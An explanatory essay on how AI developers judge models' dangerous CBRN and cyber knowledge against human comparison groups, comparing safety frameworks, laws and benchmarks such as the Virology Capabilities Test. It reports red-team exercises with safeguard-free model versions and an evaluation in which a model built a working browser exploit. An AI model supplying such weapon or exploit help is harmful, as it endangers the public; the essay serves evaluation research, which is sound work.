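# Human comparison groups for judging dangerous knowledge in AI models

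## Why does a score on a dangerous-knowledge test need a comparison group?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test whether their models can help someone cause severe harm. These tests, run before or after a model's release, are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The harms of most concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. Developers publish the results in model reports, or system cards, and use them to argue that a model is safe enough to release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, describes them as a key component of companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

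Evaluations take several forms. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model by any means they can think of. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. A benchmark is a simpler test, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring key that yields a percentage. It is quick to run and easy to repeat, but the percentage means little by itself. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark, which isn't enough to determine the real-world risk. The questions might be ones that any undergraduate could answer, or ones that most professors couldn't.

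The usual remedy is to have people take the same test. These people are the comparison group, or reference population, and their score under stated conditions is the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It recommends recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is sensible for measuring progress toward human-level general intelligence. But most such adults would score close to zero on questions about growing viruses, so a model could beat them by a wide margin without knowing anything a weapon-maker needs.

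### Knowing and being able to

Hazardous knowledge means the facts and practical know-how that would help someone make or use a weapon or carry out a serious attack. Some of it is in textbooks, but much of the rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, so evaluators want to know whether models have absorbed any.

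OpenAI built a multiple-choice test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the questions span five stages in the creation of a biological threat. Some are meant to be so obscure that a person outside the field would have to track down the researchers who published the relevant papers. Others concern troubleshooting and are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure themselves.

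Public benchmarks test knowledge less directly related to weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses practical problems from virology laboratories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the language model Beam, notes that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

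That gap is wide. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing fourteen people. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the cult had planned to turn the liquid into an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds of people or more. Instead, its members punctured plastic bags with umbrella tips and let the sarin leak onto the carriage floors. The chemistry had worked well enough, but the cult failed at dispersal. Most AI evaluations in biology do not cover that stage, since they concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen in the laboratory.

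The tests also don't measure motive. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks with biological weapons remain extremely rare. Many people who have never hurt anyone would also score high on a knowledge test.

### Norms and criteria

A driving test result is criterion-referenced, which means it shows whether the test-taker can do a stated task. Everyone who can pull out safely, obey the signs and park may pass, regardless of how other candidates do. A class ranking is norm-referenced because its meaning depends on how other people did on the same test. Ranking third out of thirty shows where a pupil stands among classmates, but not whether any of the thirty can do algebra.

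Criterion-referenced measurement, which reports how much of a defined body of skill a student has mastered, goes back to a 1963 article by the American psychologist Robert Glaser. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an essay by the education researcher James Popham for the educators' association ASCD, describes how Glaser came to the idea. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainee bomber crews by ranking them against earlier trainees, which worked well when the air force had a limited number of places to fill. He later took up teaching methods so effective that nearly every student came close to a perfect score, which made ranking them pointless. Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list, whoever else took the test. The same pupil may be at the 98th percentile or the 30th,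 depending on how well the others spell.

Popham argues that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe the inferences people draw from test scores, not the tests themselves. He also argues that "criterion" should refer to the body of skill being tested, not the pass mark. A driving test needs both a list of manoeuvres and a maximum number of faults. Similarly, a benchmark that could certify a model as dangerous would need questions covering what an attacker must get right, and a pass mark that somebody had linked to success in an attack.

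"Dangerous" is a criterion, or fixed standard. A model meets it if someone could use the model to do harm they couldn't otherwise do, even if every biologist and every rival model scored higher. Most published results are instead norms, which compare a model's score with those of people or other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its VCT result with human experts' score of 21.1% on the text-only questions, and places Beam among the highest-performing models. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has two human baselines: 80% for a consensus of experts and 63% for a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile. Every model in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* beat the 63% and none beat the 80%, so whether the models outperform experts depends on which baseline is used.

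The word "expert" can also confuse readers, because it means someone with advanced training in the field, but each study sets its own threshold. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), some models outscored experienced laboratory experts, who had "at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field" and hands-on laboratory experience. A reader who assumes these experts were virology professors will misread the comparison.

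Other models are an even less stable basis for comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a very volatile reference point because AI is progressing so quickly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to look unremarkable beside the last, the absolute level of dangerous knowledge can become alarming without any single comparison showing it.

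In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) rule out, on ethical and security grounds, testing dangerous knowledge by having someone build a weapon. They recommend harmless proxy tasks, but concede that success at a proxy does not always predict success at the real task. A comparison group helps evaluators relate scores to real-world ability because they know things about people that they did not learn from a test. For example, a virologist who answers a third of the questions correctly can usually also run a virology laboratory. If a model matches her score, evaluators may be tempted to assume that it has her other abilities too.

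A high score on a virology test is weaker evidence of practical skill in a language model than in a person. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, explains that psychological and educational tests are calibrated on a defined human population and may not be valid outside it. The same concern applies to virology tests. A person who knows why a cell culture died has usually spent years working in a lab, but a language model can know the answer without that experience.

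A low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. McCaslin and colleagues include a made-up model report in which the developer states in advance that a score below 60%, the baseline for science and engineering undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. The reasoning is that a multiple-choice test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below undergraduates on the test will not be able to help with the work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and would call for further testing.

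### Four groups of people

An evaluation can involve four groups of people, and reports often conflate them. The comparison group provides the score that the model's score is compared with. The assumed users are the people the developer imagines the model helping, often novices with no training in the hazardous field. A third group writes and checks the questions. A fourth grades the answers, unless the questions are multiple choice or a second AI model does the grading.

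McCaslin and colleagues want each group described separately, and their sample texts show how much the groups can differ. The assumed users are a small group of people with at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000 to spend. Two microbiologists with PhDs write the marking scheme, two more check it, and another five grade the answers. Fifteen specialists with PhDs and an average of twelve years' experience supply the human baseline. If combined into one report, these samples would assess the danger from novices using 24 people with PhDs and no novices.

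Having experts write or grade a test does not show how well experts would score on it. Questions written by experts can be much too hard for the typical expert. Virologists developed and reviewed the VCT, yet the experts who took its text-only part answered only about one in five questions correctly. Grading doesn't provide a comparison group either. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Google asked domain experts to judge whether its Gemini models had correctly answered 50 adversarial questions on CBRN topics. The experts' verdicts show how often the models were right, but not how many of the 50 questions the experts, or anyone else, could have answered.

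### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 short-answer questions on laboratory work in virology, so guessing earns almost nothing. The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 40 questions correctly. Members of the public average 8, biology students 15, and specialists working alone 35. A team of specialists who are allowed to confer gets 60 right.

The model's score is five times the public's score of 8, so the test covers something that the model partly knows and most people do not. But the public's score is a low bar, because a member of the public with a free afternoon and a search engine might beat it too. Unless the people tested had both, the gap does not measure what the model adds.

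The model scores 40 and the students score 15, so the model answers more of these questions correctly than the students can from their courses alone. A student who consulted the model could score below 40 if she asked the wrong things or overruled a correct answer, or above 40 if she caught some of its mistakes. Only an experiment in which students answer the questions with the model's help can show how much it would change their scores.

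The model's 5-point lead over specialists working alone is the result most likely to make a headline. If the questions are a random sample from a larger stock, a score of 40 out of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points (the square root of 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 is 4.9). Another hundred questions could easily reverse the order, though comparing the answers question by question might give a more precise estimate of the difference. Even a solid lead would show only that the model does better than the average specialist on questions of this sort. The average of 35 may include a specialist who answers 70% of the questions in her own subfield and few of the others, and an attacker might need knowledge from only that subfield.

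The team scored 60, so qualified people can answer at least twenty of the questions the model missed. On this test, the model is no substitute for such a team. It could still be harmful, since nobody has shown that an attack requires even 10 correct answers.

None of the four comparisons shows whether an attack with the model's help would succeed. An attack requires a series of steps, and the total score doesn't show which questions the model got right. Its 40 correct answers may cover every step of one procedure or only some steps of many. The test also doesn't cover the purchase of materials, hands-on skill or the release of the agent, which is where Aum Shinrikyo went wrong.

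Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, which is people's performance with the AI system divided by their performance without it. If students went from 15 correct answers to 30, the uplift would be 2. If people can do nothing unaided, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given those people a wholly new capability.

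A threshold is a capability level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Whether a model has reached it depends heavily on the kind of person named in the threshold. With the invented scores above, the model has probably reached a threshold set at the level of the average specialist, allowing for statistical noise, but it has not reached one set at the level of a specialist team. If the threshold is substantial help to a student, we can't tell whether the model has reached it until students have tried the model.

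## Which people do safety frameworks and laws have in mind?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out their thresholds and usually describe the kind of person they imagine the model helping. California law now requires such a document, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for one.

### OpenAI's novice and OpenAI's expert

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this uplift against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so the baseline excludes rivals' current chatbots.

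A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous. A second way to reach Critical, which has no assumed user, is for the model to be able to engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once it is connected to laboratory equipment.

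If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. It therefore matters a great deal in practice whether OpenAI assumes the user is a novice or an expert.

OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which includes a biology graduate but excludes most of the public. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions less skilled people, with "minimal expertise", who might recreate biological threats. It also mentions highly skilled actors who might use a model to build weapons.

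The High level also doesn't specify how many novices a model has to enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the wording could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. In a population of a million people with the right background, 0.01% is a hundred people. If thirty graduates tried a task with the model's help and all failed, we would know that the model doesn't enable every novice, but almost nothing about whether it enables one in ten thousand.

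OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September 2026 flagship model, summarizes the High level as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and the Critical level as an expert pursuing a novel one. This summary gives no separate level to an expert who gets help with a known pathogen or a novice who gets help with a novel one.

The case of the expert with a known pathogen, or something close to it, has already come up. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the OpenAI model, from July 2026, gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", meaning work that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A human still had to supply judgement the model lacked, the report added.

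OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, puts "minor uplift" to experts in the lowest of three tiers, alongside models that are barely more useful than a search engine. The upper two tiers repeat the wording of High and Critical. Meaningful uplift to experts is too much for the lowest tier but reaches the top tier only if the expert is working on a new threat, so meaningful uplift to an expert working on a known threat has no clear tier. This gap had little practical effect here because OpenAI was already treating Sol as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

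OpenAI has started to look at novices and new threats, with experts playing the novice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They judged that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats.

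An expert standing in for a novice can keep her questions vague, but she can't help recognising a promising answer. That probably biases the exercise towards finding danger. The weak result is therefore somewhat more reassuring, though two people can try only a limited number of prompts.

These definitions may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*, saying the document no longer fits the systems the company is building. The old levels were still in use on 30 October, when OpenAI classified GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, as High in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

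### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its thresholds in a Responsible Scaling Policy. Until 2026 the most important threshold in practice was the one for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the level as being for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The policy gave an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. A higher threshold concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams.

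Anthropic's graduate and OpenAI's novice are much the same person, but the companies differ on what a model must help that person do. OpenAI's High level requires only help with creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, made sarin but botched its release. A model that could have helped the cult make the liquid but not release it would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is doubtful that it would meet Anthropic's.

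Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its system cards from that year use two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and still assumes a user with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and assumes a more capable user, for example a moderately resourced team with expert backing. This structure is now close to OpenAI's, which also links less skilled people to known threats and more skilled people to new ones.

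The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes its assumed users by their resources rather than their education. Its CBRN level concerns models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. A virologist with a doctorate but little money or equipment would be an expert under OpenAI's scheme and a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's. Using expected harm also partly answers the objection about 0.01% of novices, because it depends on how many people might try and how likely each is to succeed, though somebody has to estimate those numbers.

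xAI, which makes the Grok models, took another route in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its criterion for releasing a system was that the system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. This measures how reliably the model refuses, whoever is asking, and leaves open what the model knows or whom the knowledge would help. A comparison group has no role in such a criterion.

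### What the laws say about the user

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

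Here "expert" describes the help, not the recipient, which could be a graduate or a state laboratory. The obvious way to test whether help is expert-level is to compare it with what experts provide, so experts are a natural comparison group. But the law doesn't specify which experts, and a hospital microbiologist would set a very different standard from a veteran of a weapons programme. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which serves as a kind of baseline. It leaves developers to set the thresholds, which they must describe in their frameworks.

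The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is even less specific about who might misuse a model. It covers the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers matter mainly to novices who couldn't previously have mounted an attack, while greater impact matters to specialists who already could. The code doesn't define either group, and it too calls for developers to draw up their own risk tiers.

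In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. While the order was in force, companies could tell whether they had to report a model without testing it on non-experts, because an interim rule based the requirement on the amount of computation used to train it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

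OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer used this freedom. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both the California law and the European code, and adopted California's scale of harm, which is more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the new document's CBRN tiers describe the novice and the expert in the same words as the older one. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document on 28 May 2026.

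| Threshold or definition | Person helped | What the help must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat, or a full production cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 threshold (2025) | Person or group with a basic technical background | Creating or obtaining a CBRN weapon, and deploying it |
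| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Person or group with a basic technical background | A known chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A novel weapon with potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actor with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
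| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody named | No outcome named; the criterion is the share of restricted queries answered |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody named; the help is "expert-level" | Creation or release of a CBRN weapon, as part of a catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | "Malicious actors" | Easier entry or greater impact |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "Non-experts" | Design, production, acquisition or use of a CBRN weapon |

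### One model on both sides of the line

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

This need not be a contradiction, even though CB-2 is the level with the more capable users, because the level also requires a particular kind of weapon. A well-resourced group might get a great deal of help from Mythos 5 with a known agent, or with a new one of limited reach, and neither would count. Resources could also matter, because a rich organisation can check the model's suggestions in its own laboratory and discard the bad ones, which a moderately resourced team may not be able to afford. Significant uplift to the rich organisation therefore doesn't guarantee significant uplift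 to the moderately resourced team.

If we accept Anthropic's finding as it stands, Mythos 5 would exceed a threshold that read simply "significant uplift to well-resourced actors". Google DeepMind's level concerns actors with low to medium resources, and OpenAI's High level concerns novices, so the finding doesn't show whether the model reaches either one. A novice might gain more than the well-resourced group because she starts with less, or gain less because she can't tell good advice from bad. OpenAI's Critical level would depend on whether the experts had developed a highly dangerous new threat. California's definition might be met if the assistance was as good as an expert's and could contribute to fifty deaths.

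These answers differ because the definitions differ, and none of them requires any further fact about the model's knowledge. Two companies could run the same tests, get the same results and announce opposite conclusions, even if each followed its own framework exactly.

The people a threshold describes may not be the people who can use the product. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses fewer questions on sensitive biology. According to Infobae, OpenAI provides it only to organisations that show a legitimate mission in the life sciences and control who logs in. That keeps out most of the novices described by the High level, so a misuser is more likely to be a trained person inside one of these organisations. OpenAI lists insiders among the threats it considers, but neither the High nor the Critical level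 describes a trained insider working with a known pathogen.

### Thresholds about novices, tests against experts

The most direct test of a threshold about novices would be to have novices use the model, but much of the evidence developers publish compares the model with people who have doctorates.

TroubleshootingBench, a test in the GPT-6 Astra card, asks the model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write down procedures they had used themselves. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample, and described the failed result. The test has 156 questions, three on each of 52 procedures. None of the procedures is available online.

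OpenAI set a human baseline by giving the test to twelve other PhD experts. It uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have the capability in question. With only twelve people, this is roughly the third-best score. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. The result counts towards the High level, which is about novices, but no novices took the test, with or without Astra.

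The multiple-choice test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific raises the same issue. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a Gryphon test when refusals counted as wrong and 85.0% when they counted as right, against an indicative threshold of 80% for High. In 2025, OpenAI reported that expert consensus also scored 80% on its Gryphon test on tacit knowledge. If the threshold comes from that score, OpenAI is judging a question about novices by whether the model can match several experts who pool their answers.

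A threshold about novices can reasonably be tested by comparing the model with experts, because the novice needs an adviser and the test measures how good an adviser the model would be. OpenAI illustrates its second tier, which concerns novices, with a model that supplies detailed information a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or on the open internet, similar to what a person would get from dealing directly with subject-matter experts. A model that knows as much as the experts gives the novice something like a consultant, while one that knows less is a poor substitute for an expert.

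But a good consultant doesn't guarantee a good result. A novice with an excellent plumber on the phone can still flood the kitchen, because she has to describe the problem accurately, notice when an answer doesn't fit what she sees, and carry out the instructions by hand. A test taken by the model alone doesn't measure whether a novice can do these things.

Because experts are hard to beat, an expert baseline makes it easier for a model to stay below the threshold. Suppose that a model scored 30% on TroubleshootingBench, and that science graduates would score 5%. The model would be under OpenAI's indicative threshold, yet it would correctly answer many questions that the graduates could not. McCaslin and colleagues' made-up model report uses the undergraduates' own score to rule out danger, which is a much harder standard for the developer to meet. However, the model in this example would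 be wrong more than twice as often as it was right, and a graduate who couldn't tell which answers were right might be worse off for asking. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the benchmark score which is larger.

The Astra card's current set of Critical tests doesn't use experts as the comparison group, even though the Critical level assumes an expert user. In each test, the model predicts the results of unpublished or held-out biological experiments. In one, it estimates how mutations change the activity of a human protein, and in another, it predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry receptors from various mammals. OpenAI set preliminary pass marks for these two, and for a third test on the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, after internal discussion and a survey of fourteen outside experts.

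Astra scored below the pass mark every time. Its best score on the protein test was 0.40, with a pass mark of 0.60, and a version of the model trained not to refuse scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, with a pass mark of 0.75. But the fourteen experts gave opinions about where the pass marks should be, and the card includes no scores for people who attempted the predictions, so a reader can't tell whether a good virologist with the same data and software would reach 0.75 or struggle to reach 0.30. OpenAI acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult and expects to revise them.

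The part of Critical that involves no human user is at an even earlier stage. For GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside group ran a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for what would be concerning. This part of the definition is about whether the model can do the whole job alone, so the lack of a threshold doesn't come from choosing the wrong people for comparison.

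Chemistry gets less direct attention than biology. OpenAI uses biological evaluations as the indicators for its combined biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The High threshold covers chemical threats too, but the human baseline for TroubleshootingBench consists of biologists.

Cybersecurity is easier to assess than biology in one respect, because testers can have a model attempt the real task in a controlled setting. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human intervention. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser, and after 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI also tested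 the model on an operating system and used several benchmarks before concluding that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Because this evidence is criterion-referenced, OpenAI didn't need to know how many human hackers could have done the same. Biology has no equivalent evidence, since testers there have to rely on proxy tasks.

### Claude Opus 4 and the decision of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk because CBRN knowledge was improving from model to model.

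The following month Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined how good the underlying evidence was. Of the eight AI developers they looked at, four had published nothing about biological evaluations, as far as they could tell. Anthropic was the most thorough, with ten evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on the safeguards.

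Part of Ho and Berg's case concerns benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations and half of OpenAI's. Models had overtaken the human experts on most of the public ones. But several of these tests are only loosely connected to weapons work. In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology benchmarks, the model has to find errors deliberately inserted into published procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct procedure. The WMDP questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. They took the virology test, VCT, more seriously because it targets tacit knowledge, but they remained sceptical about inferring uplift from any test of this type.

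Like McCaslin and colleagues, they treat a low score as reassuring and a high one as ambiguous. A high score is even more ambiguous for Anthropic's threshold, because the model is compared with experts but the threshold concerns amateurs.

One of Anthropic's evaluations, an uplift trial, came closer to the threshold. It compared participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon with those of people who had only the internet. The internet group's baseline was 25%. Anthropic described one of its warning lines as a fivefold uplift, which puzzled Ho and Berg, since five times 25% is 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, even a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold uplift. The line made sense if scores could go higher, but Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

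This matters because an uplift trial is the kind of study that can connect a model with the assumed user, and readers of this one couldn't work out what result would have counted as dangerous. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed marking scheme for acquiring a weapon would help people trying to get one. Ho and Berg accept that but doubt that revealing the range of possible scores would help anyone build a weapon.

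Ho and Berg also consider objections that sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism might raise to the whole set of tests. One is that written tests miss the manual side of tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg think this objection has some force, though they note that virologists don't seem to rate manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Another objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A possible reply is that plenty of people already have access to one. Even if that is true, most people with access to a virology laboratory have had some training, so the reply mainly concerns attackers more qualified than an amateur, and Anthropic's threshold may not have been about them.

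Experiments in real laboratories would help, and Anthropic said at the time that it had funded longer-term studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg expect even these studies' results to be open to dispute. A trial could exaggerate the danger if the practice task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find. It could understate the danger if participants have a few weeks while an attacker has years and is considerably more determined.

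Comparing models from different companies was no easier. Ho and Berg regarded OpenAI's o4-mini as about as capable overall as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have performed in Anthropic's trial. Whether an equally knowledgeable model received ASL-3-style safeguards depended partly on which company had built it.

### The precautionary reply

Developers' answer to all this is that they don't need proof. In its statement on Opus 4, Anthropic claims only that it could not exclude the risk. OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT agent, a product that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent* card states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat the launch as High anyway. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as the company's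 practice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new threshold.

The reply makes the mismatch less of a problem. A comparison with experts is weak evidence that a model helps novices, but if the model outperforms most experts at troubleshooting, there is good reason not to be confident that it doesn't help them. OpenAI makes a related distinction when it notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't establish that it has.

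Precaution is easier to defend when the danger is severe and the safeguards are tolerable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models under the High and ASL-3 safeguards. But a precautionary classification tells outsiders very little about the model. After Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had received their safeguards, it was still unclear whether a science graduate could do anything dangerous with either of them. When doubt is enough to require safeguards, a company also has less reason to pay for the expensive trial that would remove the doubt, although Anthropic did commission some.

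Precaution is far more disruptive at the Critical level, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Even so, Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 after finding only that the model might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It did not pause work over biology, where Astra's scores were below all the provisional lines. Those lines are based largely on where experts said they should be, so the case for continuing depends on whether the experts were about right.

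## What does it show when a model outscores experts?

The best-known comparison between language models and biologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. In April 2025 they announced that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

The questions in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* came from 68 virologists, who submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio threw out any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

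For the human baseline, each virologist named the methods she knew best and received questions on those. No one received a question she had written or reviewed, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

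The experts averaged only 22% on questions about their own work, partly because of how the test is marked. In the multiple-choice format, each question lists between four and ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If every question had six statements, and a virologist judged each statement correctly 78% of the time with unrelated mistakes, she would get all six right on 0.78⁶, or 22.5%, of the questions. Someone who judged 87% of the statements correctly would score 43%. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore double the final score, so the marking rule is part of the reason a model can appear twice as good as the experts.

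The answer key is also limited to what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio found some questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and saw this as a sign that expert knowledge was becoming a less reliable standard. If any of those answers were right, the models' scores were too low.

### Thirty-four virologists out of 36

SecureBio also reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that person had answered. This is a fairer comparison than 43.8% against 22.1%, because o3's 43.8% covers the whole test and each virologist saw only part of it.

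Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, an article from May 2026, reports that about three dozen experts took the test. If the number was exactly 36, o3 beat 34 of them and lost to two. Because the sample is so small, the exact 95% confidence interval for 34 out of 36 is wide, running from 81% to 99%, so the share of virologists who could beat o3 might be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

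With 36 experts in the comparison group, each person accounts for 2.8 percentage points of a model's percentile rank. AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile and SecureBio puts it at the 94th, a difference of less than one virologist. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, outscored 53% of the experts, which would be 19 people, with a confidence interval from a little over a third to a little over two thirds. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, says only that GPT-4o matched the median virologist, which is about as much as the data support.

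These intervals assume that the 36 participants were a random sample of virologists. SecureBio recruited them by email and at a virology conference, and people who volunteer for a difficult test may do better or worse on it than their colleagues would.

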